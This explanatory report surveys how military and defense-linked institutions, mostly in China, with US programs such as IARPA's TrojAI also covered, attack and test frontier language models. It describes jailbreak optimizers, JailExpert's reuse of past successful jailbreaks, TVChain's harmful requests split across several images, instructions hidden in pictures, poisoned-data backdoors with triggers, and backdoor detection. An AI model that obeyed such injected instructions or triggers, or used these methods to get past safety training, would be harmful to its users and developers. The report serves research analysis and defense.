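# How defense research institutions study the vulnerabilities of civilian frontier AI models

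## Defense laboratories and the ways a language model can be attacked

A defense research institution does research for armed forces or a weapons program. It may be a military unit or university, a weapons laboratory, a defense agency, or a contractor institute that works mainly for defense clients. In recent years, such institutions in several countries have published papers on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Civilian companies build the most capable ones, known as frontier models, so armed forces depend on, and worry about, a technology they did not make. Their researchers try to break the models, test them, adapt them for military work, and train smaller models on their output.

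How much an outsider can learn from such a paper depends on who wrote it and on what its numbers measure.

### Degrees of military affiliation

Military units write some of the papers. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, gives its units five-digit cover numbers, which can identify a paper's authors. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a review for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, suggests that one group of authors may belong to the PLA Rocket Force, since numbers beginning with 96 go to that service. Other units also have an ordinary name. The China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center is also Unit 63820, according to the database of China's defense industry maintained by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI).

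Military universities, such as the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, train officers and do research under military command. A weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos in New Mexico designs nuclear warheads, but it belongs to the US Department of Energy rather than the Pentagon, and much of its science has no military purpose. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has no laboratories. It pays universities and companies to do the work, so its name tends to appear in a paper's acknowledgments rather than beside the authors' names. Federally funded research centers are an American hybrid, run by a university or nonprofit but working mainly for the government. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the Pentagon, is one.

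The hardest institutions to classify are civilian universities with defense ties, especially the seven Chinese schools known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, which include Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology. They answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the defense industry. Murphy (2024), in *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, describes them as neither civilian universities nor purely military academies. Joske (2019), in *China Defence Universities Tracker*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, prefers to call them defense universities. About half of their research spending goes to defense, which supports Joske's label, but just under 30% of their employed graduates join the defense sector.

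Many universities outside these seven have weaker defense ties. By Joske's count, China's defense industry agency and its predecessor had signed agreements since 1999 to help develop 61 more universities, including Tsinghua and Peking. More than 150 universities held credentials for classified weapons projects in 2017. A loose definition of "military" can therefore include a great deal of ordinary Chinese computer science. It could cover two recent academic surveys of attacks on language models, though both are general reviews of public literature. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes mostly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which was one of the original Seven Sons in 1961 but has since left the group, and one of its co-authors works at Microsoft. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes mainly from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, which CASI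 lists as a "military-affiliated university".

The publishing institution matters because a paper from a numbered unit means that somebody in the armed forces spent staff time on the question. A paper by a professor at one of the Seven Sons may come from a military project or a doctoral student's own idea, and readers cannot tell which from the university's name. Headlines tend to omit this difference. Aaj News used the headline *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* for a Reuters story that drew partly on Jamestown Foundation research. Cheung's review for the foundation covers PLA universities and a numbered unit, but also one of the Seven Sons, a state-owned electronics group and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

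A reader who relies on a paper's English author line can also make the opposite mistake and miss a military connection entirely. Joske found that many defense laboratories on civilian campuses drop the word "defense" from their English names, so that a "national defence science and technology key laboratory" becomes a "national key laboratory".

A study's funding is often better evidence of its purpose than its authors' affiliations. Cheung describes one study, by authors from two PLA universities and an undisclosed unit, that was funded by a project on data security in military big-data collection. That funding ties the work to a military purpose far more firmly than the affiliations do. Murphy similarly advises universities weighing a collaboration to consider the project, the people and the field as well as the school.

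### What access allows

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behavior. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it and change it.

An attacker's access to a model largely decides which attacks are possible. Xu and colleagues describe a black-box attacker as one who can only send inputs, read the outputs and try again, perhaps practicing on a substitute model. A white-box attacker also has the parameters and the architecture, and can calculate how each small change to the input shifts the chance of a forbidden answer, which makes it possible to search for a working attack instead of guessing. An outsider can normally attack a closed model only as a black box, while an open-weight model allows both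 kinds of attack.

Most published attacks still need only black-box access. Of the 34 that Xu and colleagues catalog, only six require the model's weights. The effort varies widely. Attacks on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, used between about 900 and 444,000 tokens (word fragments).

An attacker can also develop an attack on one model and then try it on another. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the best method succeeded about 43% of the time on the second model. But all three target models were fairly small and had open weights, so the experiment did not measure the case that worries closed developers most, in which someone develops an attack on a downloaded model and then uses it against theirs.

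Developers also lose control of a model once others download its weights. The company behind a closed model can log suspicious requests, block accounts or change the model, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy, and its owner can retrain it in private. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot retrain the model, so the attack success rates they report for open-weight models probably understate what a determined owner could do.

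Security researchers write such assumptions down as a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what access they have and what they could damage or take. The standard US taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is organized in much the same way. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge of how the system learns.

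### Five terms

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its safety training should have led it to refuse. For example, if a model refuses to explain how to make a bomb, a user might ask for a story in which a character explains it.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Suppose an assistant summarizes a person's email, and one message contains a line in white text telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The user did nothing wrong and may never notice. Cheung reports a military version from Nanjing University of Science and Technology, one of the Seven Sons, where researchers hid lines of text in pictures of military hardware such as tanks. The text told the model what to do, and all three models named in the review, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two versions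 of Claude, reportedly did it. (Cheung's footnote for this experiment leads to a paper on watermarks. The title that fits, on prompt injection in military command systems, is in a different note, under Jiang Biyi and colleagues.)

A backdoor is behavior that someone plants during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code except when a request mentions a particular project, and then leave a security hole. An attacker needs access to the training data or the weights to plant a backdoor. Ordinary testing is likely to miss it because the testers do not know the trigger.

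Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset. An army could fine-tune an open-weight model on its repair manuals so that it answers mechanics' questions. But Chen and colleagues also list fine-tuning as a method of attack, because it can train a model to stop refusing requests.

Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Researchers in Cheung's review who may belong to the Rocket Force distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into small models that summarize computer code. Distillation doesn't disrupt the teacher, and the usual objection to it is that the developer's terms forbid the copying.

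### Attack success rate

Most attack papers report one main number, the attack success rate, which is the share of test requests on which an attack gets the forbidden result, given a stated number of tries and a stated judge. For example, a researcher runs the attack on 50 harmful requests and has a person or a program judge the answers. If 20 requests produce a forbidden answer, the rate is 40%.

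The number of tries matters more than one might expect. Take an attack that works on 5% of single tries. The chance that it fails once is 0.95, and the chance that it fails ten times in a row, if the tries are independent, is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. So it succeeds at least once on about 40% of requests:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

With 100 tries the figure passes 99%, even though the attack itself is no better. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula and warns that it may not hold when an attack learns from its failures or when some requests are harder than others.

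The second condition makes a big difference. Suppose the attack always works on 5% of the requests and never on the rest. Its success rate is then 5% after one try and still 5% after ten. So even when tries are independent, a single-try rate of 5% can become anything from 5% to 40% after ten tries, depending on how the successes are spread over the requests. Converting one paper's rate into another's therefore requires the results for each request.

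Repeated tries also raise the success rate in real experiments. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, one automated judge counted success on half of the requests, though some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues reexamined a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The new method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of success, so the comparison gave almost no evidence about which method was better.

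An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge, the method used to decide whether the attack worked. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 final answers from one of the target models, they found that 31 had simply translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but would not help a criminal. A judge that is stricter on one attack may not be stricter on another. A third judge gave a fiction-based attack a success rate of zero, while the language model gave it 37.3%.

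A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look more vulnerable than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks actually succeed half the time on both models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are nonetheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on each model. Checking the judge against human labels helps, but human labelers also disagree with each other. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) gives an agreement score of 0.823 for the human labels in one test set, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

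The requests may be poorly chosen. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. Authors also choose which results to report. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) objects that papers often report results only for an attack's best settings, and proposes publishing how far the best result lies from the average.

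Comparing a success rate from a PLA journal with one from an American laboratory is therefore an unreliable way to tell which side has the better attack. Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable, provided the number of tries, the judge and the requests stay the same.

### How well models resist

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models, which makes their survey a useful yardstick. These are the averages across all 13.

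| Model | Release | Weights | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 2024 | Closed | 16.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 2025 | Closed | 23.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 2025 | Closed | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Max (Alibaba) | 2025 | Closed | 35.1% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 2024 | Open | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 2024 | Open | 56.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 2023 | Closed | 59.2% |
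| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | Open | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 2025 | Open | 61.8% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 2023 | Open | 61.9% |

The survey's text puts Claude 3.7 at about 17%, level with o1-mini, but its 13 separate results do average 23.2%.

Xu and colleagues interpret the results as progress, with older models weak and recent ones much stronger, but the table only partly supports this. Qwen3 was among the newest models tested and did about as badly as Mistral 7B from 2023. The division between closed and open weights fits the results better, since every closed model except the aging GPT-3.5 did better than every open one. This does not prove that openness causes weakness, because several of the open models are small, and a company can put filters around a closed model that a downloaded copy of an open one lacks.

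Average success rates also hide the worst case, which is what matters when an attacker can choose the method. One attack succeeded against Claude 3.7 only 1% of the time, but another succeeded 79.5% of the time by rewording a request and placing it inside a harmless-looking task such as completing code.

None of the ten models in the survey is a current frontier model, so the results do not show how robust today's best models are. The ten are closer in age to the models in the defense literature. Cheung estimates that Chinese academic and military journals publish work one to two years after it is done, so the papers in that review mostly describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. A high success rate in such a paper may be due as much to the age of the target model as to the attack.

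## Attack studies from Chinese military institutions

Researchers at the college of command and control of the PLA's Army Engineering University in Nanjing have written a literature review on jailbreaking. *A review of black-box jailbreak attacks on large language models for optimization* (Tao, Huang et al., 2026) covers attacks that need only the access an ordinary user has. Five of its seven authors work at the Army Engineering University and two at Sichuan University, whose journal published it. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, a civilian funder, supported the review.

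Tao and colleagues argue that handwritten jailbreaks seldom work and soon go out of date, because developers keep improving their models' safeguards. White-box methods need a model's internals, and the prompts they find often fail on other models. So the review concentrates on programs that improve a jailbreak by trial and error. Such a program sends the target a prompt, scores the reply and uses the score to decide what to send next. Tao and colleagues divide these programs into four classes:

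- Genetic algorithms keep a population of prompts, discard the ones that score badly, and combine and randomly alter the rest, much as a breeder works over generations.
- Reinforcement learning trains a separate program to choose the edits. It earns a reward when an edit brings the target closer to answering.
- Fuzzing comes from software testing, where testers feed a program masses of slightly altered inputs until something breaks. Here the inputs are jailbreak templates.
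- In the last class, another language model does the rewriting. It can read the target's refusal and try a different approach.

They find that existing defenses fall short in real-time performance, generalization to new attacks, and what they call "attack-defense balance". The last seems to mean the trade-off between blocking attacks and keeping the model useful. A filter that slows every reply or refuses harmless questions makes the model less useful, even if it stops every jailbreak. They recommend defenses that adapt as attacks change, and standard benchmarks for comparing defenses.

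This is mostly an ordinary academic review, but Cheung points to a more aggressive passage about distilling "attack knowledge" into small, fast tools that can attack continuously. The passage claims these tools work very well against commercial models with strong safety training. The idea makes sense, since a small model trained on a large one's successful jailbreaks would take little compute to run. But Tao and colleagues list no experiments or new tools among their contributions, so the claim about effectiveness probably rests on other groups' results. The passage is weak evidence that the PLA has such a tool.

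### Jailbreaks from the National University of Defense Technology

Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university in Changsha, have built and tested their own attacks. One is JailExpert. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025) describe it in full in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* and have published its code. Eleven of the twelve authors have NUDT addresses, and the other is at Inner Mongolia University.

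Most automated attacks start afresh on each new model and waste what they learned on the last one. JailExpert keeps records. For each past attempt it stores the original request, the disguised version, the type of disguise, and a count of successes and failures. It then sorts the attempts by how the disguise changed the request's meaning:

Δ = Φ(J) − Φ(I)

Here I is the original request, J is the disguised one, and Φ is a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. JailExpert groups attempts with similar values of Δ. Given a new request, it starts with the group that seems to fit best, tries the others if that fails, and updates its counts as it goes.

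Wang and colleagues tested JailExpert on 110 harmful requests and seven models: three small Llama models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and counted an answer as a success only if it got the top score for harmfulness. They compared JailExpert with seven published attacks, including examples of two of Tao's classes, fuzzing and rewriting by a language model. The results for JailExpert and five of those attacks are below.

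| Attack | How it finds a prompt | Average success, seven models | Success on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Calculation on an open-weight model's internals | 26% | 3% |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a language model | 38% | 36% |
| GPTFuzzer | Fuzzing | 66% | 49% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewriting inside prepared scenarios | 66% | 59% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | A language model that collects its own strategies | 73% | 76% |
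| JailExpert | Reuse of past successes | 90% | 76% |

Wang and colleagues slightly overstate JailExpert's advantage. They write that every rival averaged below 70% and that JailExpert did best on every model, but AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 73% and tied with JailExpert on GPT-4.

JailExpert also had a head start. Before the test, the researchers ran four of the older attacks on the same seven models, using different requests, and loaded the successes into its records, giving it 163 to 328 examples for each model. Without these records, its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell by more than 60%. So the comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that an attacker with a library of successful jailbreaks beats one without.

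JailExpert also worked when its library came from a different model than the one it attacked. With records only from Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 99% of those to Gemini 1.5 Pro, both closed models. Xu and colleagues' survey had tried transferring attacks only between open-weight models. Both closed models are old now, and the result may not hold for their successors.

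JailExpert also needs fewer queries. Wang and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the success rate by the number of queries, and their figures for GPT-4 work out at about 7 queries per request for JailExpert, 17 for AutoDAN-Turbo and more than 200 for GPTFuzzer. An attacker who fails 200 times gives the developer many chances to notice and close the account. The researchers similarly expect future defenses to tighten after failed attempts.

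The defenses they tried did little. A filter for unnatural text barely changed the results, and OpenAI's moderation tool cut the attack success rate on GPT-4 Turbo only from 95.5% to 92.7%. Meta's Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify harmful content, did best, but 62.4% of attacks still succeeded.

In *TVChain*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) attack models that can read images. Most of the authors are at NUDT, and one is at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, the PLA's main research academy. The other two are at civilian institutions, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Chongqing University. The paper appeared at AAAI, a large international AI conference.

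Older attacks of this kind put the forbidden request into a single picture, which the model may recognize as harmful. TVChain spreads the request over several pictures that each show only part of it, and the accompanying text leads the model to work out the whole. The attacker gets only one exchange per request. Yu and colleagues tested eleven models on two public collections of harmful requests, HADES and MM-Safety, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. The table shows figures for VisCRA, the strongest earlier attack they tried, before each slash and for TVChain after it.

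| Closed model | HADES | MM-Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 56.6% / 74.1% | 45.9% / 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 66.0% / 82.3% | 76.5% / 78.3% |
| QvQ-Max (Alibaba) | 66.3% / 83.7% | 68.6% / 90.7% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 11.7% / 23.9% | 9.6% / 16.2% |

TVChain beat the older attack in every comparison, though by as little as two points on Gemini. It did far worse against o4-mini, released in April 2025. Yu and colleagues attribute this to safety monitors that reason about a request before the model answers. Stronger safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text a developer gives the model, made o4-mini more resistant still. If newer models have kept that kind of protection, the rates for GPT-4o are a poor guide to their vulnerability.

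On HADES, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 94.9% of the older single-picture attacks but only 15.6% of TVChain's split-picture attacks. JailGuard, a defense that alters an input several times and checks whether the model's answers diverge, flagged 73.6% of TVChain's attacks. Yu and colleagues call their attack robust to all three defenses they tried, but that is hard to reconcile with JailGuard's detection rate.

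Splitting a request across images was not new either. *PRISM* (Zou, Ying and colleagues, July 2025) had described a jailbreak that uses a sequence of images and also relies on the model to put the pieces together.

### Instructions hidden in pictures

In a study from Nanjing University of Science and Technology, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed text hidden in pictures of tanks and warships. This attack is a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak, so it harms the model's user. If an intelligence analyst relies on a model to sort photographs, an enemy who can hide text in them could influence what the analyst sees.

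The study appears to be a 2025 paper by Jiang Biyi and colleagues in *Command Information System and Technology*, a specialist journal, on prompt injection attacks and defenses for vision-language models in military command systems. Cheung reports that the models "allegedly" obeyed, but doesn't give the number of images, describe the defense promised in the title, or give a success rate, so the models could have obeyed every time or once in twenty tries. Cheung also doesn't explain how the researchers hid the text, which greatly affects the difficulty of the attack. Small print in the corner of a photograph is easy to add and find, while changing the pixels in a way people cannot see takes more work.

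Civilian researchers have done both, and their papers make the Nanjing result credible. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, calls putting text in an image a "simple yet effective" way to mislead a model. Zhu reports that the attack needs little computing power and works particularly well on large models. A model has to read the text before it can follow it, which may help explain the effect on large models.

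Other researchers have tested the method with text on real objects. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, a 2026 paper, reports tests on ten models in simulated and real settings. The attack succeeded up to 98% of the time and still worked when the researchers varied the distance, angle and lighting. The 98% figure is the best case, but even a much lower rate would matter to anyone flying a camera over a battlefield.

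*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) uses misleading signs to take over robots controlled by a vision-language model. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026), the team designed attacks for self-driving cars, drones making an emergency landing and drones on a search mission. This work comes from civilian universities, but a search drone is at least as close to military use as a photograph of a tank.

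Researchers have also made progress in hiding attacks in images. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Prompt Injection Attack on Multimodal Large Language Models*, hid imperceptible instructions in images and aimed them at closed models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, found that tiny changes to a picture can steer a model's output precisely. SecurityWeek reports that an industry team started with images that had failed as attacks because the target either could not read the text or refused to follow it. As with JailExpert, the team used freely available models to develop its attack. It adjusted the pixels using four open embedding models, which represent images and text as numbers, and then tried the results on closed models including GPT-4o and Claude.

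Prompt injection works because models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. *Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares it to SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types a database command into a form that expects a name. According to the survey, an attacker can hide instructions on a public website, in an email, in an image, or in text that a user is tricked into pasting. Planted web pages and emails can reach an army's internal system only if it reads the open web or outside email, but a reconnaissance system has to process images of things the enemy controls.

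Jiang Biyi and colleagues tested whether Western models can be hijacked, as Cheung says, but it isn't clear whose systems they had in mind. Their paper covers attack and defense in command systems and appeared in a Chinese journal for people who build them, so it could equally be a warning to the PLA about its own plans. The choice of GPT-4o and Claude doesn't settle the question, since researchers often test those models simply because they are well known.

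Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) work at the Beijing Institute of Astronautical Systems Engineering, which designs rockets. *Multimodal deceptive adversarial architecture for C4ISR system based on large models* proposes using models that handle text and images to deceive an enemy's command system and to detect the enemy's deceptions. C4ISR is the military term for the systems that collect intelligence and pass on orders. The models are tools for the attack rather than its target. Zhang and colleagues argue that the design would be fast, flexible and easy to expand, but their summary reports no trial against a civilian model or anything else.

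### Attacks through a copied model

A military project on data security funded the black-box attack study by Shi Jiale and colleagues, who are from the Air Force Engineering University, the PLA Information Engineering University and a unit not named in the paper. Cheung includes the study among papers about distilling Western models, but it probably belongs to a different line of research, which began with image classifiers, programs that label a picture as, for example, a "truck" or a "ship".

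Researchers found years ago that a change too small for people to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label with great confidence. In the notation of Jiang, Yang and colleagues, slightly simplified, the attacker looks for a change δ such that:

M(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ < ε

M is the classifier, x the original picture, y the correct label, and ε a limit that keeps the change δ small. Finding δ is fairly easy with the classifier's weights, because the attacker can calculate which pixels matter most. Without the weights, an attacker can send the classifier many pictures, record its outputs and train a copy on them, a method called distillation. The attacker then finds δ using the copy and tries the altered picture on the original. This often works because models trained to do the same job tend to make similar mistakes.

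In this method, the copy is a tool for the attack. The title of Shi and colleagues' paper, "Black-box attack method based on improved knowledge distillation", fits that description well. Cheung instead takes the purpose to be building tools for distillation. But in Cheung's own summary, the researchers distilled several teacher models into a stand-in and then attacked it, which seems closer to the ordinary method.

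The target was most likely an image classifier. Neither the title nor Cheung's summary mentions language models, and similar papers from the same period are about images:

- At Harbin Institute of Technology, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Research on generative adversarial attacks under black-box conditions*, trained a network to produce altered images that fool classifiers it has never seen.
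- *Latent danger zone*, a paper listed by Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons, distills information about which parts of a picture matter from two different kinds of image network. The altered pictures then work on both kinds.
- Two researchers at a civilian university in Anhui, Zeng and Fang (2025), in *基于替代模型的黑盒迁移攻击方法* (a black-box transfer attack based on substitute models), trained a copy by distillation and used it to attack the original. When any wrong label would do, they succeeded more than 70% of the time. One of their tests used CIFAR100, a standard set of small photographs.

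An image classifier is a natural target for an air force. It might be used in a missile seeker or a system that finds aircraft in satellite pictures, and a small change that makes it miss a plane would clearly be useful to an air force. Shi and colleagues could still have attacked a language model, since an attacker can copy those too. But until someone shows that they did, the paper shouldn't count as evidence that the PLA can break into ChatGPT or Claude.

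The survey by Jiang, Yang and colleagues has nine authors, one of whom works at the Institute of Computer Application of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the laboratory that designs China's nuclear weapons. But Zhejiang University led the work, civilian grants funded it, and its forty pages cover published research on attacks and privacy leaks. The affiliation shows only that at least one researcher at the weapons laboratory follows the subject.

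The Chinese title page lists the first author's second affiliation as Guizhou University's 人民武装学院, the People's Armed Forces College. The English version calls it the "College of Renwu", a transliteration of the Chinese abbreviation that a foreign reader would not understand. Joske found a similar pattern in the English names of defense laboratories.

The survey also shows the delay Cheung warned about. The journal received it in April 2024 and published it sixteen months later, in August 2025, when much of what it describes as new was two years old.

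### Backdoors

Outsiders can't easily plant a backdoor in a closed model because they control neither its training data nor its weights. Planting one is easier when someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on data from the internet, as both companies and armies do.

*VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Beihang University's research portal, describes planting backdoors in models that read images and produce text. The researchers added poisoned examples containing a trigger while the models were being trained to follow instructions. Beihang, one of the Seven Sons, is a defense-linked university rather than a military one.

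At the People's Public Security University, a police university in Beijing, Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also developed an attack, which spreads an invisible trigger across an image. In *Backdoor attack method for visual language models based on block perturbation*, the attack made the model produce malicious text 96% of the time with no more than 5% of the training data poisoned, and detectors caught it less than 15% of the time. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 images, 5% would be 500, which would be harder to insert unnoticed into a private collection than into a public dataset that anyone can add to.

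The police university is a useful comparison, though not a defense research institution, because the Ministry of Public Security paid for the study through its own technology program. That funding is a clearer sign of official interest than anything in JailExpert or TVChain, which acknowledge ordinary civilian science programs.

### How military the work is

Apart from the institutional address, nothing in the JailExpert or TVChain paper would look out of place in research from a civilian university. JailExpert is built from four attacks that other researchers had already published. TVChain was tested on public collections with categories such as animal cruelty, self-harm, fraud and hate speech. Neither paper reports results for military requests, such as help with choosing targets.

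The attacker Yu and colleagues imagine is also a civilian, a typical user who can ask one question, cannot retrain a model, and may be malicious or just badly informed. TVChain's success rates were measured for this kind of attacker, who is much weaker than a state. An intelligence service could open thousands of accounts, try as often as it liked, and practice on its own copies of open-weight models.

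The stated purpose is defensive in both cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could misuse JailExpert, but say they focus on finding flaws in models in order to strengthen them. Almost everyone who publishes a jailbreak says this, so it is weak evidence of a defensive purpose. Publishing the code is better evidence, because it lets OpenAI, Google and Meta study the attack and train against it. A military that wanted to keep a working attack for later would have good reason not to publish it, though it could publish some attacks and keep others.

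A more military purpose is visible in Jiang Biyi and colleagues' work on command systems, in the proposal for deceiving an enemy's headquarters, and in the funding of Shi and colleagues' study. The accounts available in English give no published success rate for any of these against a named frontier model. The best figures come from NUDT's papers, which have little visible military purpose. Combining those figures with the purpose of the other work can make the research sound far more alarming than any single paper does.

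A jailbreak is a general tool, so a method tested on questions about fraud may work just as well on questions about hacking a power station. TVChain succeeded against GPT-4o 84% of the time in MM-Safety's malware category, compared with 66% across the whole collection. The researchers didn't need a military test set to learn something a cyber unit could use. But anyone else who read the paper could learn the same thing, and civilian papers have reached similar results.

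## Attack studies from the United States and other countries

The jailbreak papers from China's National University of Defense Technology report success rates against named American models. The best-documented American programs on attacking AI report no such figures for any frontier model, American or Chinese. They mostly concern systems that the US government might use itself, and the worry is that someone has sabotaged a model, that a chatbot will give military doctors bad advice, or that an enemy will confuse a driverless truck. Public accounts of these programs mention no help from the models' developers, whereas some agencies run tests jointly with developers.

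### Planting backdoors to see who can find them

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for US intelligence agencies, started a program called TrojAI in 2020 to detect backdoors in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the program's methods and results at length.

IARPA is an intelligence body, so TrojAI is only partly defense research. Three of the four groups that ran the tests do defense work. Sandia National Laboratories designs parts of nuclear weapons, and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute work largely for the Pentagon. The fourth, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a civilian agency in the Department of Commerce. It hosted the public leaderboard and trained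 many of the test models.

One of the models they examined was a copy of Meta's Llama 2 that other researchers had poisoned with a backdoor for a competition at ETH Zurich. The model refused to help rob a bank, but it agreed when the same request ended with the backdoor's trigger, a particular plant name. In two poisoned copies of Google's Gemma 2, the trigger was an ordinary English word, "thick" or "seriously", and it made the model condescending.

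The evaluators ran TrojAI as a series of contests. In each round they trained backdoors into some models and left others clean. Research teams at universities and companies studied sample models and wrote programs to identify the ones with backdoors. The evaluators then ran those programs on models that the teams had never seen. The first rounds used image classifiers, and the evaluators added language models only after Meta released the weights of Llama in 2023. The teams received finished models with little or no information about their training, much as an agency does when it downloads a model or buys one from a contractor.

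Most teams settled on one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model suddenly misbehave. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge it more successful, especially on larger models.

The search is harder in text than in pictures. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 33 trillion possible triggers of just three tokens:

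32,000³ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹³

Nobody can try every possible trigger phrase, so a detector has to use the model's weights to narrow the search to promising candidates. The trigger could also be a topic or a turn in the conversation rather than a fixed phrase.

Distillation can help detect backdoors when a detector has few sample models to learn from. One team trained several student models on a suspect model's outputs and compared them with the original. If the original had a backdoor, the student models differed measurably from it, presumably because they had learned its normal behavior but not the backdoor.

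### How good the detectors were

TrojAI scored detectors with a measure called ROC-AUC. Each detector gives every model a suspicion score s, and the measure is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one:

AUC = P(s_poisoned > s_clean)

A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. In the language-model round of April 2024, four teams' best detectors each scored 1.

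That result is less impressive because the backdoors were strong. To qualify for the round, every trigger in a poisoned model had to work more than 95% of the time. The models were also not very capable. They had to score only 38% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets 25%.

The Software Engineering Institute then tried the same four detectors on 12 language models whose backdoors worked less reliably. NIST had trained these models but left them out of the contest because they didn't meet the 95% rule. The detectors' scores varied a lot, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few to estimate any detector's accuracy precisely. But in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. So weak backdoors sometimes escape detection, but it is hard to predict when.

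An attacker might choose a weak backdoor because it takes fewer poisoned examples, which makes it harder to notice, and it may still work if the attacker can try repeatedly. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the chance of at least one success grows with the number of tries. A backdoor that works one time in ten has about an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent tries. That might be enough for someone who wants one security hole in a large program, but not for someone who needs a missile defense system to fail at a particular moment.

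Detectors also raise false alarms. Clean models learn accidental shortcuts, such as recognizing cows by the grass behind them, and Reese and colleagues found that detectors can flag these "natural trojans" as planted ones. False alarms matter more in practice than in a contest, since most downloaded models are probably clean. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of poisoned models but also flags 5% of clean ones, it would flag about 51 of the 1,000 models, only one of them poisoned. The other 50 might still be worth checking, because an attacker can sometimes exploit an accidental shortcut.

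The evaluators also tried to detect backdoors as they were triggered by training simple classifiers, known as linear probes, on a language model's internal activity with and without the trigger. The probes' average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The signal usually appeared by the model's fourth layer, long before the output. But training such a probe requires examples that contain the trigger, and a defender who had those would already know most of what the probe could reveal.

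### What TrojAI left unsolved

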